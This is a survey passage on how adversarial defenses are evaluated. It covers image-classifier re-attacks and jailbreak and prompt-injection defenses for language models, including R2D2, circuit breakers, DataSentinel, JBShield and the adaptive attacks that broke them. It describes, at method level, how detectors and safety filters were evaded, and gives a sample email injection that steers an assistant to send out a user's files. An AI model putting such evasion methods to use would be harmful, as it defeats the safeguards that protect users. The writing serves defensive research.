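The most persuasive evidence was visual. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey image, changed it to raise their model's score for "apple", and got a recognizable picture of an apple. In the same test, ordinary networks usually produce meaningless noise, while many robust networks produce recognizable shapes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose attacks look meaningful to people will also be robust. The pictures also seemed to rule out gradient masking, because following the gradients had clearly produced meaningful images.

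But even if many robust models have meaningful gradients, that does not imply that every model with meaningful gradients is robust. The grey-image test puts no limit on how much each pixel can change, so it reveals little about adversarial examples within 8/255 of a photograph. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also made recognizable pictures from ordinary pretrained classifiers that had not been made robust. They did this by building the perturbation from several resolutions at once and adding noise and small shifts, so meaningful pictures can come from the way an attack handles resolution and noise.

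### The re-evaluation, step by step

In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024), Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues trained the defense with its released code. Under AutoAttack, their models were 61.8% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% accurate on CIFAR-100. The higher published figure for CIFAR-10 came from larger models that were not released.

The researchers first checked the original evaluation with a test by Zimmermann and colleagues that plants adversarial examples for an attack to find. The attack found only 60% of them, below the 95% needed to pass. Plots of the loss around an image showed tall, narrow spikes, which mostly disappeared when the researchers held the random choices constant.

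They then strengthened the attack in stages. The table shows the accuracy left after each stage on 100 test images, as reported in the first version of their paper. The last row gives the corrected final result.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Attack a copy without CrossMax, then transfer | 32.6% | 22.2% |
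| Average gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Continue on the real defense | 19.8% | 12.5% |
| Repeat the last stage, with a coding error | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Corrected attack | 11% | 14% |

Running plain PGD for longer lowered accuracy by 8 points more than AutoAttack did on CIFAR-10 and 13 points more on CIFAR-100. The next stage replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that easier network, and tried the resulting images on the real defense. This removed another 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 12 on CIFAR-100. CrossMax had therefore hidden adversarial examples, since the images should have failed if it made the network robust. It probably hid them because only one layer supplies the k-th highest score for a class, and that layer can change as the attack proceeds.

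Averaging over random draws improved the attack by 3 to 5 points. Continuing the attack on the real defense added another 7 or 8, because the images were by then close enough to fooling the defense that CrossMax's misleading gradients mattered less.

### The error in the attack

The last stage of the original attack violated the threat model. Fort could not reproduce the near-zero results with code that tracked the size of every perturbation. He then read the attackers' code and found the reason, which he described in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025).

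Each round of the attack correctly limited changes to 8 levels out of 255, but measured them from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. A pixel value of 120 could move to 128 in the first round, 136 in the second and 144 in the third. Fort measured largest changes of 15.8 levels after two rounds and 23.6 after three. The default was 20 rounds, which allowed changes of up to 160 levels, more than enough to turn any picture grey.

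The figures of 3.5% and 0.3% are therefore not reliable evidence about the defense at 8/255. Jie Zhang, the first author, confirmed the problem by email on December 10, 2024, and Tramèr acknowledged it publicly two days later.

The error may also have affected the stage before the repeats, because it started from images the attack had already changed. That stage's CIFAR-100 score of 12.5% was slightly below the corrected final score of 14%, but random variation could explain the difference.

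The corrected attack still removed most of the claimed robustness, reducing it from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Both results are far below those of minimax training.

Fort reads the remainder more favorably. He describes Zhang and colleagues' target as a weak demonstration version, and reports that a stronger one using all 54 layers of the network kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under his own attacks within the limit. That figure is preliminary and an upper bound, and it is about half of what the best minimax-trained network scored.

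He also argues that some successful attacks should not count as failures, because they change what people see. In a November 2024 lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of possible labels. Most people called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the model had. This fits Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate that roughly 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer match their original label. But two chosen images and a short list of labels are not enough to establish how often this happens, and a rate of roughly 10% would not explain a loss of 34 or 51 points.

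The remedy for the coding error is simple. After correcting their attack, Zhang and colleagues recommended saving the adversarial examples and checking them with a separate script. The script loads each original image x and its attacked version x′, and confirms that

$$\max_i \left|x'_i - x_i\right| \le \frac{8}{255}$$

The script should also confirm that every pixel value is valid and run the unmodified defense on the saved images. Because it shares no code with the attack, a mistake in how the attack tracks its perturbation limit cannot affect the check. Outsiders could also use the script to verify a claimed break in minutes, without repeating days of computation.

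## 2023 and 2024: jailbreak defenses scored on fixed prompts and generic attacks

Papers on defenses against jailbreaks, which get a language model to help with requests it should refuse, usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds. A low ASR makes a defense look strong, but as with image classifiers, another prompt might work where the tested attack failed. Unless replies are misjudged, the ASR can therefore overstate a defense's robustness but not understate it.

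### What changes from images to text

An image attack can follow the gradient by changing every pixel slightly. Text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list, with no intermediate values between them. The best-known automated attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a suffix to the request and improves it by swapping tokens. The gradient only indicates which swaps might help, so the attack has to run the model on hundreds of candidates at each step. The search is difficult because it can't follow the gradient in small steps, even though it has far fewer options than an image attack. A 20-token suffix drawn from a list of 32,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁰ versions, compared with 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions of a CIFAR-10 image.

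*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports that one GCG attack on a model with 7 billion weights took 20 minutes on a high-end processor. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) notes that, for this reason, attacks on language models were historically less effective than attacks on images.

Jailbreak papers also have no agreed perturbation budget, because an attacker may write any prompt. The only limit is the attacker's effort, measured in steps, queries, turns or hours, and each paper sets its own limits. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different test set-ups in earlier work on automated attacks. Ulurmak and Kurban's *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) still found no common protocol for comparing leading models.

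Scoring an attack also requires judging whether a reply counts as harmful help. HarmBench uses a language model for this, and its judgments matched human judgments on 93% of a validation set. The 7% disagreement rate is as large as some of the attack success rates below.

The attacks in these papers fall into a few families:

- **Suffix optimizers**, such as GCG, search for tokens that make an agreeable reply more likely.
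- **Attacker models**, such as PAIR and TAP, use a second language model to rewrite the request in ordinary language and try again after a refusal.
- **Static prompts** are jailbreaks that people wrote earlier, or that an attack produced on a different model.
- **Prefilling** writes the beginning of the model's reply for it, which some services allow.
- **Embedding attacks** skip text and directly adjust the numbers that represent tokens inside the model.
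- **Multi-turn attacks** spread the request over a conversation.

Embedding attacks require the model's weights, so they mainly threaten models that anyone can download. These attacks can follow a gradient smoothly, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) describes them as considerably more powerful than attacks on text.

### Filters, random edits and safety prompts

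The cheapest defenses leave the model's weights alone. A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model finds too surprising. For a prompt of n tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model typically gives each next token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. GCG suffixes look like gibberish, so their perplexity is much higher. A perplexity threshold can therefore catch them.

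SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's replies. An optimized suffix tends to stop working when a few characters change. The defense needs no training, but it runs the model several times for every prompt.

Both defenses rely on GCG's suffixes being odd. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) points out that attackers can get around both defenses with fluently written jailbreaks. A low ASR against GCG is therefore weak evidence that either defense would stop an attacker who knew about it.

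Newer filters examine the model's internal state instead of its text, but they can fail in the same way. JBShield, which had a reported ASR of 0% in some settings, flags a prompt only if separate internal scores for harmful content and jailbreaking both cross a threshold, so an attacker only has to keep one score low. Derya and Sunar added this goal to GCG's loss and reached an ASR of up to 53.4% against the detector and 30.7% against the full defense.

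A safety prompt instructs the model to refuse harmful requests. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of one on a model that accepts images and text, using 133 harmful requests. Without an attack, the prompt cut the model's compliance from 77.4% to 12.0%. The researchers then used 1,000 steps of PGD to alter the accompanying images by up to 32/255. Under this attack, the prompt no longer gave any protection, and the model complied with 91.0% of requests without it and 96.2% with it.

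Mazeika and colleagues left filters out of their large comparison because each one needs its own adaptive attack. They expected a ready-made set of attacks to be more adequate for testing defenses built into a model's weights. Results from the next two years gave little support to that expectation.

### R2D2: training against an optimized suffix

HarmBench contains 510 harmful requests, and its first release compared 18 attacks on 33 models. It also introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2, a language-model version of minimax training. Running a full GCG attack for every training example would have taken far too long, so Mazeika and colleagues borrowed an idea from free adversarial training and kept old attacks for reuse:

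1. Keep a pool of 180 attack prompts, each paired with the harmful reply it aims for.
2. Draw eight of them and improve each with five GCG steps against the current model.
3. Change the weights to make the harmful replies less likely and a fixed refusal more likely. Train on ordinary conversations at the same time, so that the model stays useful.
4. Repeat, and reset a fifth of the pool after every 50 updates.

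For an attack prompt x, the training loss is

$$L = -\log\left(1 - p(\text{harmful reply} \mid x)\right) - \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x) + L_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Training took 500 updates and 16 hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors, or 128 processor-hours, but the inner attack was short. Each update ran five GCG steps on each of eight prompts. That makes 20,000 steps in total, or about 111 for each place in the pool, and individual prompts got fewer because of the resets. For comparison, Derya and Sunar allow 600 steps for a single attack.

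GCG succeeded against the R2D2 model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% for two Llama 2 chat models. Mazeika and colleagues reported that the improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP, and suggested that training might need to include several different attacks.

### Training against changes inside the model

Most of R2D2's compute goes into trying out tokens. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) avoided this with continuous adversarial training (CAT), which attacks token embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens inside the model. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead attacks the activations of later layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied it to jailbreaks in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in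 LLMs*.

Both methods follow roughly the same scheme. Let h(x) be the internal numbers for a harmful request x, g the rest of the model, ŷ a harmful reply and y a refusal:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\left(g(h(x)+\delta),\, \hat y\right)$$

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,L\left(g(h(x)+\delta^*),\, y\right) - L\left(g(h(x)+\delta^*),\, \hat y\right)\right]$$

The loss L is small when the model is likely to give the reply in question. The attack searches for a small change to the model's internal values that makes the harmful reply likely, and training then makes the refusal more likely despite that change. A perturbation budget, ε, again limits the size of the change, but a real jailbreak may change the internal values by more than ε.

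The attack also targets one chosen reply, whereas in strict minimax training it would raise the loss on the refusal. Engstrom and colleagues had criticized adversarial logit pairing for a similar choice. The choice is easier to justify here because a jailbreaker usually wants a particular kind of reply.

CAT takes ten gradient steps per attack and limits the perturbation to 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. The ten steps require 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's five GCG steps. One weight update took 3.2 seconds with CAT and 1,568 seconds with R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that CAT reduces total computation by a factor of 299, but they assume 2,000 updates for R2D2, while Mazeika and colleagues report 500. With 500 updates, the factor would be about 75.

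LAT used PGD at four layers, combined with attacks on the embeddings. Sheshadri and colleagues report that it needed over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 and about 36 times fewer processor-hours. On Llama 2, it matched or beat R2D2 on all but one of their measures.

In the tests, training against internal changes did protect models against real text, which had been the main uncertainty. PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against a similar model trained with CAT. A control model with the same kind of fine-tuning but no attacks gained no robustness. Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under GCG, although the p-value of 0.0075 implies that this rests on only four data points. One model resisted every attack they tried, but they tested only 40 requests, so the true success rate for the same attacks could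 still be about 7%.

Extra refusal training accounted for part of the improvement. Sheshadri and colleagues measured ASRs on Llama 3 before and after each stage:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training, no attacks | Refusal training with internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |

Refusal training alone achieved most of the reduction for GCG and prefilling, but it made the model worse against PAIR until the internal attacks were added.

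Researchers still build on this approach. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) justifies working with embeddings by the amount of computation that token attacks require. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some token attacks to CAT and takes about as long to run. The same paper cites evidence that training on suffixes of one length can protect against quadratically longer ones, which would make short attacks more useful for training than they look.

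### Circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues dropped the training attack. They argued that nobody can list all the prompts that might produce a harmful reply, but a defender can collect examples of harmful replies and disrupt the internal states that produce them. They called such defenses circuit breakers.

Their method fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful text, x_s, and ordinary text, x_r. If r₀ is the original model's internal state and r is the copy's, the loss is

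$$L = c_s \max\left(0,\, \cos\left(r_0(x_s),\, r(x_s)\right)\right) + c_r \left\lVert r_0(x_r) - r(x_r)\right\rVert_2$$

The cosine is 1 when two states point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term turns the copy's state on harmful text away from the original's until the two are at right angles, which often turns the reply into gibberish. The second term keeps the copy's state on ordinary text where it was. Training starts with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both. The 150 updates took 20 minutes on one A100, while R2D2 took 128 processor-hours.

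The argument holds only if different prompts for the same kind of harm lead to similar internal states. The paper's own tests only partly supported this. A model trained on one category of harm resisted requests in that category well, but its protection against other categories depended on how close they were to the trained one.

The table gives ASRs for models based on Mistral 7B.

| Attack | Ordinary refusal training | R2D2 | Circuit breakers |
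|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| TAP, made on another model | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% |
| Average of all ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

R2D2 did better against GCG, the attack used in its training, and against translated requests. Circuit breakers did better on the other eight tests, usually by a wide margin.

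The comparison is uneven because R2D2 started from the base version of Mistral and had only basic instruction training, while Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to the finished chat model. The different starting points also make it hard to tell how much adversarial training reduces usefulness. R2D2 scored 6.0 out of 10 on a test of chat quality, while the ordinary Mistral chat model scored 7.6 according to Zou and colleagues and 6.5 according to Mazeika and colleagues.

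R2D2 was the only adversarially trained model in the table. CAT was about a month old, and LAT for jailbreaks had not yet appeared. The results are good evidence that circuit breakers beat R2D2 on these attacks, but not that circuit breakers beat adversarial training in general.

### Better attacks on both defenses

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reached an ASR of 100% against R2D2 on 50 requests by adapting its attack to the model. The best earlier result was 61%, though on a different set of requests. The attack combines a type of prompt chosen for each model with a suffix improved by random search, a method Square Attack uses on images. The search uses the model's output probabilities but no gradients.

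R2D2 had trained against optimized suffixes, but the prompt around the suffix was new to it. R2D2 was especially sensitive to a type of prompt that the attack did not need for most other models. The same study also reached 100% attack success on several Llama models that had a safety prompt.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, were suspicious of the low ASR for the embedding attack. That attack had no limit on how far it could change the embeddings, and Athalye and colleagues had listed the failure of an unlimited attack as a warning sign. Schwinn and Geisler concede that the rule might not carry over directly to language models. They made three changes to the original attack:

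1. They replaced the optimizer, which had been very sensitive to its step size, with one that uses only the sign of the gradient.
2. They started from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of identical letters, which the models had tended to repeat in their replies.
3. They generated a reply after every five attack steps, 20 in all, and counted the request as broken if any reply was harmful.

| Embedding attack on circuit breakers | Mistral | Llama 3 |
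|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimizer and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| 20 replies per request as well | 100% | 100% |

They did not tune any of these settings. The first two changes took no extra computation and raised the ASR by more than 40 points on both models, so the original attack had clearly been too weak. The rest of the increase came from giving the attacker more tries, which is reasonable for a model with public weights because its owner cannot limit how many replies an attacker generates.

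The result refutes the claim of robustness to embedding attacks but shows little beyond that. The same attack also reached 100% success on three ordinary models, so it gives no reason to think circuit breakers made models more vulnerable. Schwinn and Geisler did not run the attack on R2D2, and they call the threat model unrealistic for models that users can reach only through a company's service. Text attacks on circuit breakers also appeared in 2024. Li and colleagues cite one by Thompson and Sklar that optimizes the prompt with gradients, and another adaptive attack followed in 2025.

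### People with 30 minutes

Li and colleagues asked experienced human testers to attack four defenses through an ordinary chat interface. The testers could hold a conversation of any length but could not see the model's weights or output probabilities. Up to three testers worked on each of 240 HarmBench requests, and each tester had at most 30 minutes per request. An attack counted as successful only if the tester, a human reviewer and a language-model judge all agreed.

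They also ran six automated attacks, two of which had full access to the model. All the defenses were built on Llama 3. DERTA trains a model to refuse even partway through a reply, and Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other controls on the model's internal states.

| Defense | Strongest single automated attack | Any of the six attacks | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
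| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0.0%, from its own paper | Not tested | 70.4% |

Human attackers succeeded on more than 70% of requests against LAT and Cygnet, while single automated text attacks had stayed below 6%. Circuit breakers alone were more robust, but people still broke them on about half of the requests. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, so they did not require unusual persistence.

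These figures are not directly comparable, because people had several turns and could vary the randomness of the replies, while every automated attack had one turn. About 92% of the successful attempts used more than one turn, but the study did not test the same people with only one, so it can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of human ingenuity. Zou and colleagues had limited their claim to single-turn conversations, which is a fair defense of their paper. Even so, its scores shouldn't be relied on for a chatbot, because users can always send another message.

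The study did not test Llama 3 without a defense either, so it is unclear how much protection the defenses still provided. One tester thought the LAT model was only slightly harder to break than the ordinary one.

The ranking of defenses changed too. In the tests by Zou and colleagues, Cygnet had an average ASR of 0.8%, compared with 3.8% for circuit breakers alone. Against human testers, Cygnet's ASR was almost 19 points higher than that of circuit breakers alone. Circuit breakers, which were trained without any attack, still did better than LAT. Li and colleagues excluded defenses trained against one particular attack, so their human testers never attacked R2D2.

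## 2025 and 2026: strong adaptive tests of jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses

By 2024, human testers had shown that language-model defenses with very low attack success rates could still fail against a persistent person. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere reported a larger test in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked twelve published defenses, adapting their methods to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks achieved rates above 90% against most of the defenses. The paper was published at USENIX Security 2026.

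"The Attacker Moves Second" (2025) argues that language-model defenses were being tested less well than image-classifier defenses had been a decade earlier. Papers typically reused a fixed list of old attack prompts or ran a generic attack such as GCG without adapting it to the defense.

Two of the twelve defenses defend against jailbreaks and the other ten against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in data that a model reads. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarize an e-mail that tells the assistant to send the user's files to a stranger. The user is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

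### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

The defenses fall into four groups:

- **Prompting.** Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted data. RPO adds a prompt that its designers optimized against known jailbreaks.
- **Training.** StruQ and Meta SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions in data. Circuit breakers disrupt the internal states behind harmful replies.
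- **Filters.** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor each use a separate model to flag suspicious text.
- **Secret knowledge.** DataSentinel and MELON run a hidden check whose details the attacker supposedly does not know.

Nasr and colleagues say the defenses in the second group train models against existing attacks, and compare this to training image classifiers on fixed adversarial examples. This description doesn't fit circuit breakers well, because their designers deliberately left attacks out of the training.

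There were four kinds of attack, and each defense was tested against the ones that seemed most likely to work. The gradient attack was standard GCG, which was used only against RPO because gradients are still unreliable for searching over text.

The reinforcement-learning attack used a language model without safety training as the attacker. In each five-round session, this model repeatedly proposed a text and received the target's reply and a score. It ran 32 sessions for each sample, and training then adjusted its weights toward outputs that scored well. The model also received the methods section of the paper that described the defense.

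The search attack kept a pool of candidate texts. At each step, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote some of them based on how earlier ones had done, and a second model graded the results from 1 to 10. The attack could query the target up to 800 times per scenario, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

The fourth attack was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. They wrote their own injections, watched what the agent did, and earned more points for shorter ones.

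The attackers' access varied. GCG needs the model's weights, and the reinforcement-learning attack used output probabilities to compute its scores. The search attack mostly had access only to outputs, though against filters it also had the filter's confidence. Nasr and colleagues assumed that every attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken at all. In their view, a defense that a cluster of processors can break in a day has not made the attack meaningfully hard.

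"The Attacker Moves Second" checked every successful attack by hand, which turned out to be necessary. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker found that repeating a phrase many times earned a high score, but this only exploited language models' tendency to repeat themselves. Automatic scoring also failed on some competition entries, and human judges settled the appeals.

### What the attacks achieved

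Most of the prompt-injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model works as an assistant with tools for e-mail, travel and similar tasks. The table gives results on 80 attack scenarios. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark. The last column gives the share of legitimate tasks the assistant completed across the whole benchmark. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last, which tests Meta SecAlign, because that defense is itself a model.

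| Defense | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| Meta SecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |

Meta SecAlign reported a 2% attack success rate (ASR) for the fixed attack, and the rerun gave 5%. The search attack raised the ASR by more than 90 points from either figure.

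The other defenses did no better. The reinforcement-learning attack reached a success rate of 98% against RPO and 100% against circuit breakers on HarmBench requests, and it succeeded in every case tested against StruQ. GCG reached 96% against RPO.

The fixed attack was weak even without a defense. It succeeded 0% of the time against a different model, GPT-5 Mini, with no defense, so a useless defense would have earned a perfect score there. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time against the same undefended model.

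PIGuard was the most resistant of the filters, though attacks still succeeded 71% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 49% on GPT-5 Mini. It also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed on Gemini from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks so much ordinary work will stop some attacks by accident, and it is unclear how much resistance would remain if PIGuard were tuned to be usable. Protect AI was equally disruptive, yet the search attack still succeeded against it 90% of the time, so heavy blocking alone is not enough to stop attacks.

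MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless summarizing task in place of the user's request. If the assistant takes the same actions in both runs, the instructions probably came from the data, so MELON raises an alarm. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON works and 95% of the time when the attacker had a full description.

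Nasr and colleagues warn that the scores are not comparable across defenses, because they mostly tested each defense the way its original paper did. The results are still strong evidence that the original figures were far too low.

Some of the defenses may still have helped. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses add no robustness, yet in their figures Spotlighting lowered the search attack's ASR on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. That is a large difference for 80 scenarios, although results varied a lot between runs of the search. Meta SecAlign also made attacks slower. The median successful search took 37 queries, compared with 14 on its base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Whether that counts as protection depends on what queries cost an attacker, which is the question behind cost-to-break testing.

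The study also left out a class of defenses, such as CaMeL, in which the assistant plans its actions before it reads any untrusted data, so injected text can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues excluded these because the attack would be bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They note that such designs suit only some tasks and make the assistant noticeably less useful.

### People against the search attack

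In 29 scenarios, the search attack and the competition's participants targeted the same combination of model and defense. The search succeeded in 69% of these scenarios, while the participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

The comparison is uneven, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario while the search ran once. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, and the other two did worse than the search. A fairer reading is that the search was about as good as a strong individual, and that a crowd finds attacks a single run misses. The crowd is the more relevant comparison for a defender, because a public system faces many attackers.

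The competition also recorded the share of individual submissions that succeeded, but those figures are hard to interpret. The share fell from 11.1% to 0.4% with MELON on one version of Gemini, but rose from 9.3% to 23.8% with PromptGuard on another. A filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers that much, so the increase probably reflects who took part and how much they had already practiced.

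### DataSentinel and the weak inner attack

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) is the most instructive of the twelve because its designers did use a minimax objective. It builds on an older method. Before an application processes data, a separate detector model receives that data along with an instruction to repeat a secret key, such as seven random letters, and ignore everything else. If the data contains an injected instruction, the detector may follow that instead and fail to repeat the key, so a missing key is treated as a sign of an attack.

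The detector works better if it is easily distracted, so Liu and colleagues trained it to be more vulnerable to injections. Leaving out the fixed instructions that each model receives, their objective is

$$\min_g\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x_c}\Big(-\ell(k,\,g(x_c)) - \alpha\,\ell(y_e,\,f(x_c))\Big)\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(k,\,g(x_t))\right]$$

Here g is the detector, f is the application's model, k is the key, x_c is data with an injection and x_t is clean data. The loss ℓ is small when a model is likely to produce a given output, and y_e is the output the attacker wants. The inner attack searches for an injection that makes the application do the attacker's task while the detector still repeats the key, which makes the data look clean. Training then teaches the detector not to repeat the key on those injections, but to keep repeating it on clean data. The constants α and β balance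 the loss terms.

This is a sound objective, but solving the inner problem properly would have taken a separate GCG attack for every pair of tasks. Liu and colleagues made it cheaper in three ways:

1. They ran only three rounds of training, with ten GCG steps in each. That makes 30 steps in total, compared with 20,000 for R2D2.
2. The attack optimized one short string of tokens, which every example shared. The string sat between the clean data and an openly worded injected instruction.
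3. Every training task used the same instruction, to summarize a short text.

Training took about three hours on one graphics processor and cost $0.90. The choice of ten steps is odd, because the paper reports from its test of that setting that detection is consistently good only above 100 steps. One of the two numbers may be an error.

Liu and colleagues reported that DataSentinel missed at most 7% of injections from existing attacks and falsely flagged at most 1% of clean inputs. They also wrote three adaptive attacks, one of which ran 50 GCG steps against the detector and the application together. The detector missed at most 6% of injections from these attacks, except when the application's task and the injected task were both to judge the sentiment of a text, where it missed 87%.

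Their explanation for the exception is reasonable. An attacker who only wants a negative review to count as positive can change a few words. The altered review is then an ordinary adversarial example, and it need not contain any instruction for a detector to find.

Nasr and colleagues broke DataSentinel outside this exception. They used two tasks, sentiment and spam detection, and trained an attacker with reinforcement learning to make the application do one when the user had asked for the other. The attacker got past the detector every time, and the application did the injected task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. Early attempts failed badly, and the attacker suddenly began to succeed partway through training, so a shorter test would have made DataSentinel look strong.

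The score that guided the attack included how likely the detector was to repeat the real key, which Liu and colleagues had assumed would stay secret. This advantage probably matters little, since an attacker could practice with made-up keys, as Liu and colleagues did in their own adaptive attack.

The successful attacks were fluent sentences that redefined the task. The inner attack could not produce anything like them because it could only choose one string of tokens to put in front of a fixed instruction. The detector learned to withstand that kind of injection, and a version trained without the inner attack did worse in the paper's adaptive tests, so the minimax training had some effect. But a model can have a low training loss against a weak attack and still have a very high worst-case loss, as image classifiers trained on single gradient steps did. A minimax objective helps only if the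 inner attack is strong and covers what real attackers can do. None of these tests tried a stronger inner attack, so training against one might not have made DataSentinel robust either.

### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield, the filter that reads a model's internal state, had passed an adaptive test before Derya and Sunar broke it. Its designers modified GCG to evade the filter and reported an ASR of 0%. They did not describe the modified loss in detail, and Derya and Sunar found no public code for it. A failed adaptive attack that nobody else can inspect is weak evidence of robustness, because an attack with a poorly chosen loss fails even against a weak defense.

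Derya and Sunar tested three attack losses against JBShield, using 100 harmful requests for Llama 3 8B. The first only weakened the model's tendency to refuse, and JBShield caught nearly all the resulting prompts. The second only lowered JBShield's score for harmful content. It produced usable suffixes for 94 requests, and half of those both evaded JBShield and got a harmful reply. The third combined the two goals and reached the paper's headline success rate of 53.4%.

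These percentages leave out requests for which the attack produced no suffix. The combined attack produced suffixes for 88 of the 100 requests and broke 47 of them. The second attack also broke 47, so the combined loss was no better on this measure, and evading the one score accounted for most of the combined attack's success.

The attack still worked when Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each prompt type. Its ASR ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% against the detector and from 26.4% to 38.0% against the full defense.

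They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It relies on the "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. RTV measures how closely a prompt's internal state lines up with this direction at three layers and at the last five tokens, which gives a list f of 15 numbers. It then computes how unusual the list is:

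$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

Here μ is the average list for a group of ordinary prompts, and Σ describes how the 15 numbers vary together within that group. RTV computes a prompt's distance from a group of harmless prompts and from a group of plainly harmful ones, and flags the prompt if it is far from both. It leaves plainly harmful prompts for the model to refuse.

Derya and Sunar tested RTV on 164 prompts made to beat JBShield, and it caught all of them. They also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works, and the better of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 7% of requests. That attack took 13 times as many steps on average as the attack on JBShield. An attacker has to push the model's internal state away from the refusal direction to get a harmful reply, but toward that direction to look like a harmless prompt.

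The 7% still gives an upper bound on robustness, since the attack was capped at 600 steps and most runs used nearly all of them. Successful runs took only 181 steps on average, which suggests that a longer attack of the same kind would add little, but a different kind might do better. PAIR's fluent prompts, though not aimed at RTV, evaded its detection 42% of the time, compared with 23% for the original JBShield. All the tests used one model, and RTV's designers ran the attacks on it.

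### Classifiers around a deployed model

By contrast, Anthropic tested the filters for its Claude models with large numbers of human attackers before relying on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Anthropic uses a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content, to generate a large set of synthetic training examples for the classifiers. One classifier screens the user's input, and another checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway. When a new kind of misuse appears, the company can revise the constitution and train new classifiers without retraining the main model.

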